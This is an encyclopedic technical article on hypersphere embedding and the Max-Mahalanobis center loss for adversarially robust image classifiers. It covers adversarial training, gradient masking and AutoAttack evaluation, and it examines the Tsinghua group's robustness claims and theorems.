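# Hypersphere embedding and Max-Mahalanobis center losses for adversarially robust classifiers

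## How a classifier's last layer works and how robustness is measured

Hypersphere embedding and the Max-Mahalanobis center loss are two techniques for training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to their input. A Tsinghua University group around Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu developed both between 2018 and 2020. Each technique acts on the vector of numbers that a neural network computes just before it outputs a label, and each is based on a geometric idea about how those vectors should be arranged in space. The group reported large gains in robustness, but other researchers later argued that weak tests accounted for much of the gain. How robustness is measured therefore matters nearly as much here as the geometry.

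### Length and angle in the last layer

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image, x, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer but one produces a vector z, the feature. The last layer holds one vector W_l for each class l, the class weight, and often a constant b_l, the bias. It scores each class by taking the inner product of the class weight with the feature and adding the bias. These scores are the logits, written h_l below, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

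$$h_l = W_l^\top z + b_l, \qquad p_l = \frac{e^{h_l}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Training usually minimizes the softmax cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the true class y. The loss approaches zero as p_y approaches one, and it grows without bound as p_y approaches zero.

The inner product splits into two lengths and an angle, a fact on which Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, build much of their case:

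$$W_l^\top z = \|W_l\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_l$$

Here θ_l is the angle between the feature z and the weight vector of class l. If the layer has no bias, scaling z by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number, so the largest logit stays the largest. The predicted label therefore depends on the angles and the lengths of the class weights, but not on the length of z.

The loss depends on feature length. Take two classes whose weights both have length 1, and a feature whose cosine with the true class is 0.5 and with the other class 0.3. At feature length 5, the logits are 2.5 and 1.5, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31. At feature length 20, the logits are 10 and 6, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.018. The loss is about 17 times smaller, though the angles and the predicted label are the same. Ordinary training can therefore reduce the loss by lengthening features that already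 point roughly the right way, without improving their direction.

If the last layer has bias terms, a feature's length can change the predicted class even when its direction stays the same. For example, a feature of length 1 might score 0.5 for the first class and 0.3 for the second. Adding a bias of 0.5 to the second class raises its score to 0.8, so the classifier predicts the second class. With the same bias, a feature of length 5 in the same direction scores 2.5 for the first class and 2.0 for the second, so the classifier predicts the first.

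### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input close to a real image that the classifier gets wrong. Most work on this subject uses the simplest definition of "close", that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount epsilon, the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Some papers round this to 0.031, which is slightly smaller, so their results are not exactly comparable with those at 8/255.

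A threat model specifies what the attacker may do and knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's full architecture and weights. Assuming this much knowledge is reasonable because a defense that works only while its details stay secret is weak.

With the weights in hand, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to nudge each pixel so as to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size epsilon in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and corrects itself along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

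$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss and α for the step size. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the limit. At each step it computes the gradient afresh and moves every pixel by α up or down. The projection Π then pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to within epsilon of its original value. PGD-20 means twenty such steps.

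In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier without any defense against attacks to 95.01% accuracy on clean images. Under the PGD-20 attack, its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly, was 0.00%.

### Training on attacked images

The most durable response has been to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues framed this as a min-max problem:

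$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization searches for the worst perturbation δ of each training image, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters so that even this worst case has a low loss. In practice, PGD performs the inner maximization on each batch, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images. This is called PGD-AT, or plain adversarial training. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case point is a valid direction for the outer step. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still adopts this min-max objective.

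A CIFAR-10 network trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8 (both in brightness units) classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under PGD-20. This training lowered clean accuracy by several points.

TRADES puts that price into the objective. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the clean image wrong already, or it gets the clean image right but a decision boundary runs within epsilon of it. Their training objective has a term for each:

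$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities and L is cross-entropy. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the predictions for the clean image x and its attacked version x′, regardless of the true label. The two predictions are identical when x′ equals x, so the gradient there is zero and the attack must start from a tiny random displacement.

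The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With 1/λ = 1, Zhang and colleagues got 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. With 1/λ = 6, the setting most later work uses, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%.

Three further variants matter later because the Tsinghua group combined hypersphere embedding with each of them:

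- Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, adds a penalty on the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked copy.
- FreeAT, from Shafahi and colleagues, repeats each batch several times and uses one gradient computation to update both the network and the perturbation.
- FastAT, from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, replaces the multi-step attack with a single FGSM step from a random starting point.

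### What a robust accuracy figure depends on

An attack that changes the label a classifier gives an image shows that the image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't show that the image is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and how tight that limit is depends on the attack. For example, the same network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

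Training on a weak attack can leave a network with no robustness to a stronger one. Wong and colleagues trained a network on single FGSM steps that started at the clean image. It reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 random restarts. Starting the FGSM step from a random point fixed this at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but only partly at 16/255, where *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.24% robust accuracy for the random-start version and 30.65% for training on ten-step PGD.

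Gradient masking makes a model appear robust because its gradients fail to guide attacks to adversarial examples that still exist. A defense can cause it by accident or on purpose, for instance by inserting an operation with no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on masking.

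Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that should make a reader suspicious of a robustness result. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or attacks without access to the weights may beat attacks with it. Random sampling may find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Raising the perturbation limit may not increase the attack's success rate, and the attack may still fail on some images when there is no limit.

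Increasing the feature length in the last layer can directly cause gradient masking, even though it never changes the predicted label. In the gradient that PGD follows, the true-class term is weighted by 1 − p_y and the wrong-class terms by their probabilities. In the two-class example, these weights are about 0.27 at feature length 5, 0.018 at length 20, and two billionths at length 100. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can work with small values, but not with a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero.

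Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examine a published CIFAR-10 defense for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the attack much more effective. In their full evaluation of the same model, which had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while their combined attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

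That combined test is AutoAttack, now a standard benchmark for defenses. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. The first attack runs a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice epsilon. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if too few recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. Researchers therefore don't have to choose a step size, which matters because a poor choice can make PGD look weak.

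The second attack uses the same step rule with a different objective, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{h_y - \max_{i\ne y} h_i}{h_{(1)} - h_{(3)}}$$

where h₍₁₎ and h₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiply every logit by 20 and the ratio stays put. If the earlier example gains a third class with cosine 0.1, the DLR is −0.5 at feature length 5, at length 20 and at any other length. The objective therefore shares the label's indifference to scale, which cross-entropy lacks. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of it and aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

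FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, again trying nine target classes. Square Attack uses no gradients, so masking them does not protect a model from it. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The baselines from the previous section lost less:

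| Defense (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (1/λ = 6) | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| FreeAT | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| FastAT | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |

A sound defense might lose three to five points of robust accuracy under a stronger attack. A drop of thirty points means that the original figure mostly reflected the weakness of the original attack. AutoAttack is not conclusive in every case because its settings are fixed, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for any new defense. An adaptive attack, whose objective is designed for the particular model's loss and decision rule, can reduce measured accuracy further.

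### The order of events

The Tsinghua group presented its first method at the ICML conference in 2018, where Athalye and colleagues also presented their study of masked gradients. The paper, *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, treats the features of each class as a cloud around a center and fixes the centers in advance, as far apart as possible. The name refers to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between two clouds relative to their spread.

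The second method kept those centers and changed the training loss. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which the group presented at ICLR in 2020, introduced the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which penalizes the squared distance between a feature and its class's fixed center. AutoAttack appeared at ICML that summer. Hypersphere embedding, presented at NeurIPS in December 2020, returned to softmax and adversarial training, and set the lengths of features and class weights to 1 so that only the angles between them matter.

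## The case for placing class centers as far apart as possible

Softmax cross-entropy leaves open where the features of a class end up, as long as the true class's logit is well above the others. In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Tianyu Pang, Chao Du and Jun Zhu choose these locations before training starts. They note that researchers had put great effort into the layers that compute the features but very little into the last layer, which was nearly always softmax. They replace it with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older statistical method that assumes each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points and assigns a new point to the cloud most likely to have produced it.

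Part of the inspiration was a 1975 result by the statistician Bradley Efron. He proved that if two classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, LDA needs fewer training samples than logistic regression, the two-class form of softmax, to reach a given error rate. The advantage generally grows as the clouds move apart and as one class becomes much more common than the other. Images do not form Gaussian clouds in pixel space, but Pang, Du and Zhu reasoned that a network should be able to turn them into features that do, since generative networks can do the reverse and turn random noise into realistic images.

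### From a feature to the decision boundary

Their model is a Gaussian mixture with one center per class:

$$P(y=i)=\pi_i, \qquad P(z \mid y=i)=\mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \Sigma)$$

Here π_i is the share of examples in class i and μ_i is the class's center. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely a cloud spreads in each direction, and all classes share it. The Mahalanobis distance between two centers is

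$$\Delta_{ij} = \sqrt{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_i-\mu_j)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance Δ measures the gap between two centers in units of the clouds' spread. Two round clouds with a standard deviation of 2 and centers 6 apart have a Mahalanobis distance of 3. A change of coordinates can always make the clouds round with a standard deviation of 1, and put the average of the centers at the origin, without changing any Mahalanobis distance. After that change, Δ is the ordinary distance between two centers.

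If the classes are equally common, LDA assigns each feature to the nearest center. The boundary between classes i and j is then the flat surface halfway between their centers, and an attacker who wants to turn an i into a j has to push the feature across it. Pang, Du and Zhu take d_ij, the distance from a random feature of class i to this surface, as the measure of robustness between the two classes. Along the line that joins the centers, the feature's position follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centered Δ/2 from the boundary. The average distance is therefore

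$$\mathbb{E}[d_{ij}] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\, e^{-\Delta_{ij}^2/8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{ij}\left[1 - 2\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{ij}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and π is the usual constant. The slope of this expression in Δ is ½[1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2)], which is never negative, so moving two centers apart never reduces the expected distance.

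When the clouds are well separated, the formula is very close to Δ/2. It gives 2.02 instead of 2 at Δ = 4, and 1.17 instead of 1 at Δ = 2. The difference is larger at small distances because the formula also counts misclassified features, which are already on the wrong side of the boundary. Even at Δ = 0, where the clouds coincide and the classifier can only guess, the expected distance is 0.80. Past Δ = 10 the difference is negligible, and Pang, Du and Zhu use Δ/2 from there on.

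### The closest pair sets the limit

An attacker can aim for whichever pair of classes is easiest to confuse. Pang, Du and Zhu therefore define the robustness of the whole classifier as the smallest expected distance over all pairs, which is approximately half the distance between the two closest centers. Pushing every center outward would increase this without end, so the comparison only makes sense for a fixed length. Let C be the length of the longest center. (The 2018 paper uses C for the squared length, so its C = 100 is a length of 10 here.) For L classes, the bound is

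$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min_{i\ne j}\Delta_{ij} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{L}{2(L-1)}}$$

The proof uses the fact that the smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their average. If the centers sum to zero, the average squared distance over all pairs is

$$\frac{1}{L(L-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 = \frac{2}{L-1}\sum_i\|\mu_i\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2LC^2}{L-1}$$

and half the square root of the right-hand side is the bound. Centers that did not sum to zero would have a smaller average for the same lengths, so the assumption costs nothing.

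To reach the bound, every center must have the full length C and all pairs must be equally far apart. The squared distance between two centers of length C is 2C² minus twice their inner product. Setting this equal to 2LC²/(L−1) gives

$$\mu_i^\top\mu_j = -\frac{C^2}{L-1} \quad (i \ne j)$$

Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*, derive the same value more briefly for unit vectors. Suppose L unit vectors sum to zero and every pair has the same inner product a. The inner product of any one vector with the sum is 1 + (L−1)a. Since the sum is zero, this inner product is zero, so a = −1/(L−1).

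Two such centers are the ends of a line segment, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. In general, L centers form a regular simplex, which needs L−1 dimensions, so ten classes need only nine. Features with d dimensions can therefore fit at most d+1 classes this way. With more classes, no arrangement reaches the bound, and Kasarla and colleagues describe the general problem of separating any number of classes in any number of dimensions as open.

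### Building the centers

Pang, Du and Zhu give a short algorithm that constructs the centers one coordinate at a time. It starts with μ₁ = (1, 0, 0, …) and sets every other center to zero. For each new center i, it goes through the earlier centers j in order and sets

$$\mu_i(j) = -\frac{1 + (L-1)\langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle}{(L-1)\,\mu_j(j)}$$

where μ_i(j) is the j-th coordinate of center i. This is the value that brings the inner product with center j to exactly −1/(L−1). The algorithm then sets coordinate i to whatever positive value makes the length 1. Once all the centers exist, it multiplies them by C.

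For three classes, L−1 is 2 and the run is short enough to do by hand:

1. The first center is (1, 0).
2. The second center starts at zero, so its inner product with the first is 0 and its first coordinate becomes −(1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. A length of 1 requires a second coordinate of √(1 − 0.25) = 0.866.
3. The third center also gets a first coordinate of −0.5. Its inner product with the second center is now 0.25, so its second coordinate becomes −(1 + 0.5)/(2 × 0.866) = −0.866. Its length is already 1, so a third coordinate would be zero, and two dimensions are enough.

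Multiplying by C = 10 gives (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66). Each pair has an inner product of −50, an angle of 120 degrees and a distance of 17.3, so the centers form an equilateral triangle.

With ten classes at length 10, the inner product is −100/9, or about −11.1. The squared distance is 200 + 22.2 = 222.2, so the centers lie 14.9 apart and half the gap is 7.45. The same calculation for other numbers of classes gives:

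| Classes | Angle between centers | Distance at length 10 | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 120° | 17.3 | 8.66 |
| 4 | 109.5° | 16.3 | 8.16 |
| 10 | 96.4° | 14.9 | 7.45 |
| 100 | 90.6° | 14.2 | 7.11 |

As the number of classes grows, the distance between centers in the best possible arrangement falls toward 14.14, the distance between two perpendicular centers of length 10. That arrangement places centers only about 5% farther apart than perpendicular ones for ten classes, and half a percent farther apart for a hundred.

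The figure of 7.45 also slightly overstates the classifier's robustness, because it is an average for one fixed pair of classes. An attacker can choose the nearest of the nine boundaries around each feature, and the average distance to that boundary is about 6.4 under the same Gaussian model. Both figures are distances in feature space, and the theorem does not cover how far a small change to the pixels can move the feature. Pang, Du and Zhu expected robustness in feature space to carry over to the input but did not prove it.

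*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) applies the geometric argument to adversarial training on datasets where a few classes supply most of the images. The method adds a penalty that pulls the class weights toward equal lengths and equal angles, instead of fixing them at the corners of a simplex.

### Training with fixed centers

Given a feature z, Bayes' rule turns the Gaussian mixture into class probabilities:

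$$P(y=k \mid z) = \frac{\pi_k\, e^{-\|z-\mu_k\|^2/2}}{\sum_l \pi_l\, e^{-\|z-\mu_l\|^2/2}}$$

With equal class shares, this is a softmax over the negative half squared distances from the feature to the centers. The training loss is cross-entropy on these probabilities. Training updates only the layers that compute z, since the centers and class shares are fixed. Another 2018 paper, by Wan and colleagues, also models features as a Gaussian mixture but learns the centers and covariances during training. In the conference slides for *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu justify calculating the centers in advance by saying that it gives a theoretical guarantee of robustness.

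The resulting network is close to an ordinary softmax classifier, despite its statistical description. Expanding the squared distance gives a term in ‖z‖², which is the same for every class, and a term in ‖μ_k‖², which is also the same because all centers have equal length. Both cancel, leaving a softmax over the inner products z·μ_k, as *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* shows. This is a standard last layer with no bias and fixed class weights.

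The loss therefore does little to gather features around their centers, as the theorem assumes they are. With ten classes and centers of length 10, a feature one-tenth of the way from the origin to its center has an inner product of 10 with that center and −1.1 with each of the others, so its loss is already about 0.0001. Training would barely move it further, yet its distance to each boundary is 0.745, compared with 7.45 at the center.

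Pang, Du and Zhu discuss this gap in their appendix. Fitting the features to the full Gaussian mixture would require a second term in the loss, −log P(z), which is large for any feature far from every center. They dropped this term by assuming that the features overall follow the intended distribution, and reported that the difference did not affect performance in practice. Their next method, the MMC loss, directly penalizes each feature's distance from its class center.

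The length of the centers is the only new setting. If it is too small, the clouds overlap. If it is too large, according to the paper, the network's parameters grow sharply in training and the network overfits. Five-fold cross-validation on the CIFAR-10 training set gave the lowest error at a length of 10, which the paper used in every experiment.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Pang, Du and Zhu compared their fixed centers with a standard softmax layer by training a ResNet-32, a fairly small convolutional network, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Error rates on clean images were close. The fixed centers had an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, against 0.38% for softmax, and 8.04% on CIFAR-10, against 7.13%.

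Efron's result suggested that the new layer should do better when some classes are much more common than others. In a test on 20 unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, made by discarding different shares of each class, the fixed centers had higher accuracy on almost all of them. Kasarla and colleagues later found a similar advantage for a fixed simplex under a softmax. When the rarest CIFAR-10 class had a hundredth as many images as the most common, the fixed simplex raised their ResNet-32's accuracy from 56.98% to 69.70%. Both comparisons measured accuracy without an attacker.

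The experiments used four attacks, FGSM, BIM, ILCM and JSMA. The basic iterative method (BIM) is FGSM split into r steps of size epsilon/r. ILCM is a targeted version of BIM that pushes the image toward the class with the lowest predicted probability, and JSMA changes a few pixels at a time. The perturbation limits were 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20 on a brightness scale of width 1, or roughly 10, 31 and 51 steps out of 255. Changes above 0.05 are usually visible to people.

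The strengthened baselines were softmax networks fine-tuned on a half-and-half mix of clean and attacked images. This was a weaker form of adversarial training than that of Mądry and colleagues, who attack the current network afresh at every step. In the version shown below, the attacked images had limits drawn at random between 0.02 and 0.20. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Limit | Network | FGSM | BIM | ILCM |
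|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Softmax | 20.0% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.04 | Softmax, fine-tuned | 30.3% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | Fixed centers | 91.3% | 91.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.20 | Softmax | 10.7% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.20 | Softmax, fine-tuned | 40.7% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | Fixed centers | 89.5% | 89.7% | 31.2% |

On MNIST, the network with fixed centers stayed above 96% accuracy under every attack and perturbation limit tested, while BIM with a limit of 0.20 reduced the plain softmax network to 0.3%.

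They also ran the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which works directly on the logits to search for the smallest total change that flips the label. With up to 10,000 iterations for each of nine settings, it fooled both networks on nearly every image, but it needed larger changes for the fixed centers. On the 0-to-255 brightness scale, the average distortion was 2.80 against 0.67 for softmax on CIFAR-10, and 16.32 against 8.56 on MNIST. For 1% to 5% of the images, the change needed to fool the fixed-center network visibly weakened the object, which they took as a sign of more robust features. Most of the other changes looked like random noise.

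These experiments predate AutoAttack and today's other standard tests, and several of the results match the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. Raising the limit fivefold, to a fifth of the brightness range, lowered accuracy under BIM only from 91.2% to 89.7%. Yet the C&W attack had found adversarial examples for almost every image with an average distortion under 3 brightness steps, so most of them almost certainly lay inside the 51-step limit where BIM failed to find them. BIM is also a weak search because its updates are so small that it reaches the edge of the limit only if every update goes in the same direction. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

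Rounding in the last layer may explain why accuracy is much lower under ILCM than under FGSM and BIM. A feature at its class center has a logit of 100 for the true class and −11.1 for the others, so each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that probability to zero, and the gradient that FGSM and BIM need also becomes zero. A targeted attack such as ILCM avoids this problem because the gradient for raising a near-zero probability does not vanish. However, Pang, Du and Zhu did not report the gradients.

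Two years later, the group tested the 2018 method again in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, as a baseline for the MMC loss. A ResNet-32 with the fixed centers and the 2018 loss had 92.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a smaller limit than any in the original experiments, ten steps of targeted PGD reduced accuracy to below 1% for both this model and the softmax one. Under untargeted PGD, its accuracy was 16.5% after 10 steps and 9.7% after 50, compared with 3.7% and 3.6% for softmax. The C&W attack needed about 1.4 times as much distortion as for softmax, down from about four times in the 2018 experiments.

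## Training features to gather at preset centers: the Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The 2018 loss fixed the class centers but did little to move features toward them. The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which the Tsinghua group introduced in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, penalizes the distance directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MMC}}(z,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\|z-\mu_y\|^2$$

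Here μ_y is the preset center of the true class, one of the equally spaced centers of length 10 from the 2018 method. In the earlier ten-class example, a feature one-tenth of the way from the origin to its center had a loss of about 0.0001 under the 2018 method. That feature is 9 units from its center, so its MMC loss is 40.5 and training keeps moving it toward the center. The trained network assigns an image to the class whose center is nearest.

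The 2018 paper justified its choice of centers by the distance from a feature to the decision boundary. For the new loss, the group added an argument about the amount of training data.

### Robust learning needs more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many training samples ordinary and robust classification need. Their main model has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in D dimensions, with centers on opposite sides of the origin. They set the spread of the clouds so that a single training sample is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error on clean data.

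If an attacker may now change every coordinate by up to ε, averaging the training samples still gives a classifier with at most 1% error, but it needs a number of samples proportional to ε²√D. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a nearly matching lower bound. With fewer than about ε²√D/log D samples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, no better than always predicting the same class.

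They found signs of the same problem in real images. A network that they adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

Other researchers responded by adding unlabeled images to the training set. The Tsinghua group kept the same dataset and changed how the network arranges its images in feature space. If training packs the features of a class close together, each feature has many neighbors with the same label, and the group expected this to provide enough samples locally for robust learning.

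The group presented this last step as an intuition, and the theorem does not support it. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including those that pack features together, and it depends on the number of training samples, not on how close their features are. The case for the MMC loss therefore rests more on its experiments than on this premise.

### Density between loss contours

To compare losses, the group defined the sample density near a feature z as the number of training features in a small region divided by the region's volume:

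$$\mathrm{SD}(z)=\frac{\Delta N}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)}$$

The region ΔB contains the points where the loss lies between C and C + ΔC, which is the space between two neighboring contours of the loss. The group chose this shape because training moves a feature only to lower its loss. The density of features should therefore vary mainly across the contours and stay roughly constant along them.

The region contains N·p(C)·ΔC features, where N is the number of training images under consideration and p(C) is the share of them per unit of loss at C. For a given number of features, the density depends on the volume the contours enclose, which the loss formula determines.

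### Theorem 1: softmax losses leave features room to spread

The first theorem concerns softmax losses whose logits have the form

$$h_i=-\sigma_i\|z-\mu_i\|^2+B_i$$

where B_i is a bias and σ_i describes how tightly class i gathers around its center, with larger values meaning a tighter cloud. An ordinary last layer fits this form with every σ_i equal to 1, because the ‖z‖² terms then cancel.

The proof keeps only the true class k and the highest-scoring wrong class j, so the loss is approximately log(1 + exp(h_j − h_k)). If σ_k and σ_j differ, the contours are spheres and the density is

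$$\mathrm{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_{kj}\,p_{kj}(C)}{\left[B_{kj}+\dfrac{\log(e^C-1)}{\sigma_k-\sigma_j}\right]^{(d-1)/2}}$$

Here N_kj is the number of training images of class k whose highest-scoring wrong class is j, p_kj(C) is the share of those images per unit of loss, d is the number of feature dimensions, and B_kj is a constant that depends on the centers, spreads and biases of the two classes. The expression in brackets is the squared radius of the contour.

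If the true class has the tighter cloud, the difference between the two logits peaks at one point, so the loss cannot fall to zero. The group argued that this biases the network's predictions. The effect is small unless the clouds overlap heavily. For example, with σ values of 2 and 1, equal biases and centers only 2 apart, the minimum loss is about 0.0003.

If the true class has the looser cloud, the difference between the logits grows without limit as the feature moves away. Lower losses then correspond to larger spheres, and the density approaches zero as the loss does. But the squared radius grows only in proportion to |log C|, so with equal biases, reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the radius at most about 1.4 times as long. The group also noted that batch normalization, a standard step that rescales a network's internal values, prevents features from moving to infinity.

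The formula does not apply to the ordinary softmax layer or the 2018 loss, because all of their σ values are equal. Their contours are planes instead of spheres. A feature can move any distance along such a plane without changing the difference between the two logits, so the loss does not penalize features for spreading out in those directions. However, the theorem does not show that features must spread out under softmax.

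The group also objected that N_kj is small. If N images are divided evenly among the pairs of true class and highest-scoring wrong class, N_kj is about N/L² for L classes. ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, would have fewer than two images per pair. This comparison exaggerates the sparsity because it divides the number of images for one wrong class by the volume of the whole region between the spheres, although that class scores highest in only part of the region.

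### Theorem 2: the MMC loss encloses features in shrinking spheres

Under the MMC loss, the points with loss C form a sphere of radius √(2C) around the center of the true class. The second theorem gives the density as

$$\mathrm{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

where N_k is the number of training images in class k, about N/L on average, and p_k(C) is the share of them per unit of loss. Lower losses now correspond to smaller spheres.

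With 64 feature dimensions, the exponent is 31.5, so halving the loss multiplies the density by 2^31.5, or about 3 billion, if p_k stays the same. The proof treats the space between two neighboring spheres as a shell of thickness ΔC, but the actual thickness is ΔC/√(2C). Correcting this changes the exponent to (d−2)/2 and the factor to about 2 billion.

Both figures rely on p_k staying the same, but it usually would not, because a smaller sphere has less room for features. Suppose the features of a class form a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1. Then p_k(C) is proportional to C^((d−2)/2)·e^(−C). The power of C cancels in the density, which varies with C only through the factor e^(−C).

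Suppose training pulls the whole cloud of features inward, halving the loss of every feature. Each feature's distance to the center then shrinks by a factor of about 1.4, and the density rises by a factor of 2^32, or about 4 billion.

Robustness in feature space depends on how tightly the features gather relative to the distances between centers, not on density alone. Halving the length of every feature and every center would multiply the density by 2^64 in 64 dimensions without changing any prediction. The MMC loss keeps the centers at length 10 and pulls the features toward them, which tightens the clusters relative to the distances between centers.

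### Why the centers stay fixed

The formula for the MMC loss comes from face recognition. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) penalized the same squared distance, but after each batch of training images they moved each center part of the way toward the average of its class's features in that batch.

They used this center loss only with softmax, because on its own it makes the features and centers shrink to zero. Nothing in the formula keeps the centers apart, so a network could reach a loss of zero by mapping every image to one point and moving all the centers there, without telling any classes apart. *Generative One-Shot Face Recognition* (2019) reports a milder version of the problem, in which too much training with center loss produced very short features and worse performance than leaving the loss out.

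Softmax loss provides the separation between classes that center loss lacks. Wen and colleagues tested the combination on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and found that adding center loss raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28%. Combining the two losses requires a weight to balance them, which they set to 0.003 for this test.

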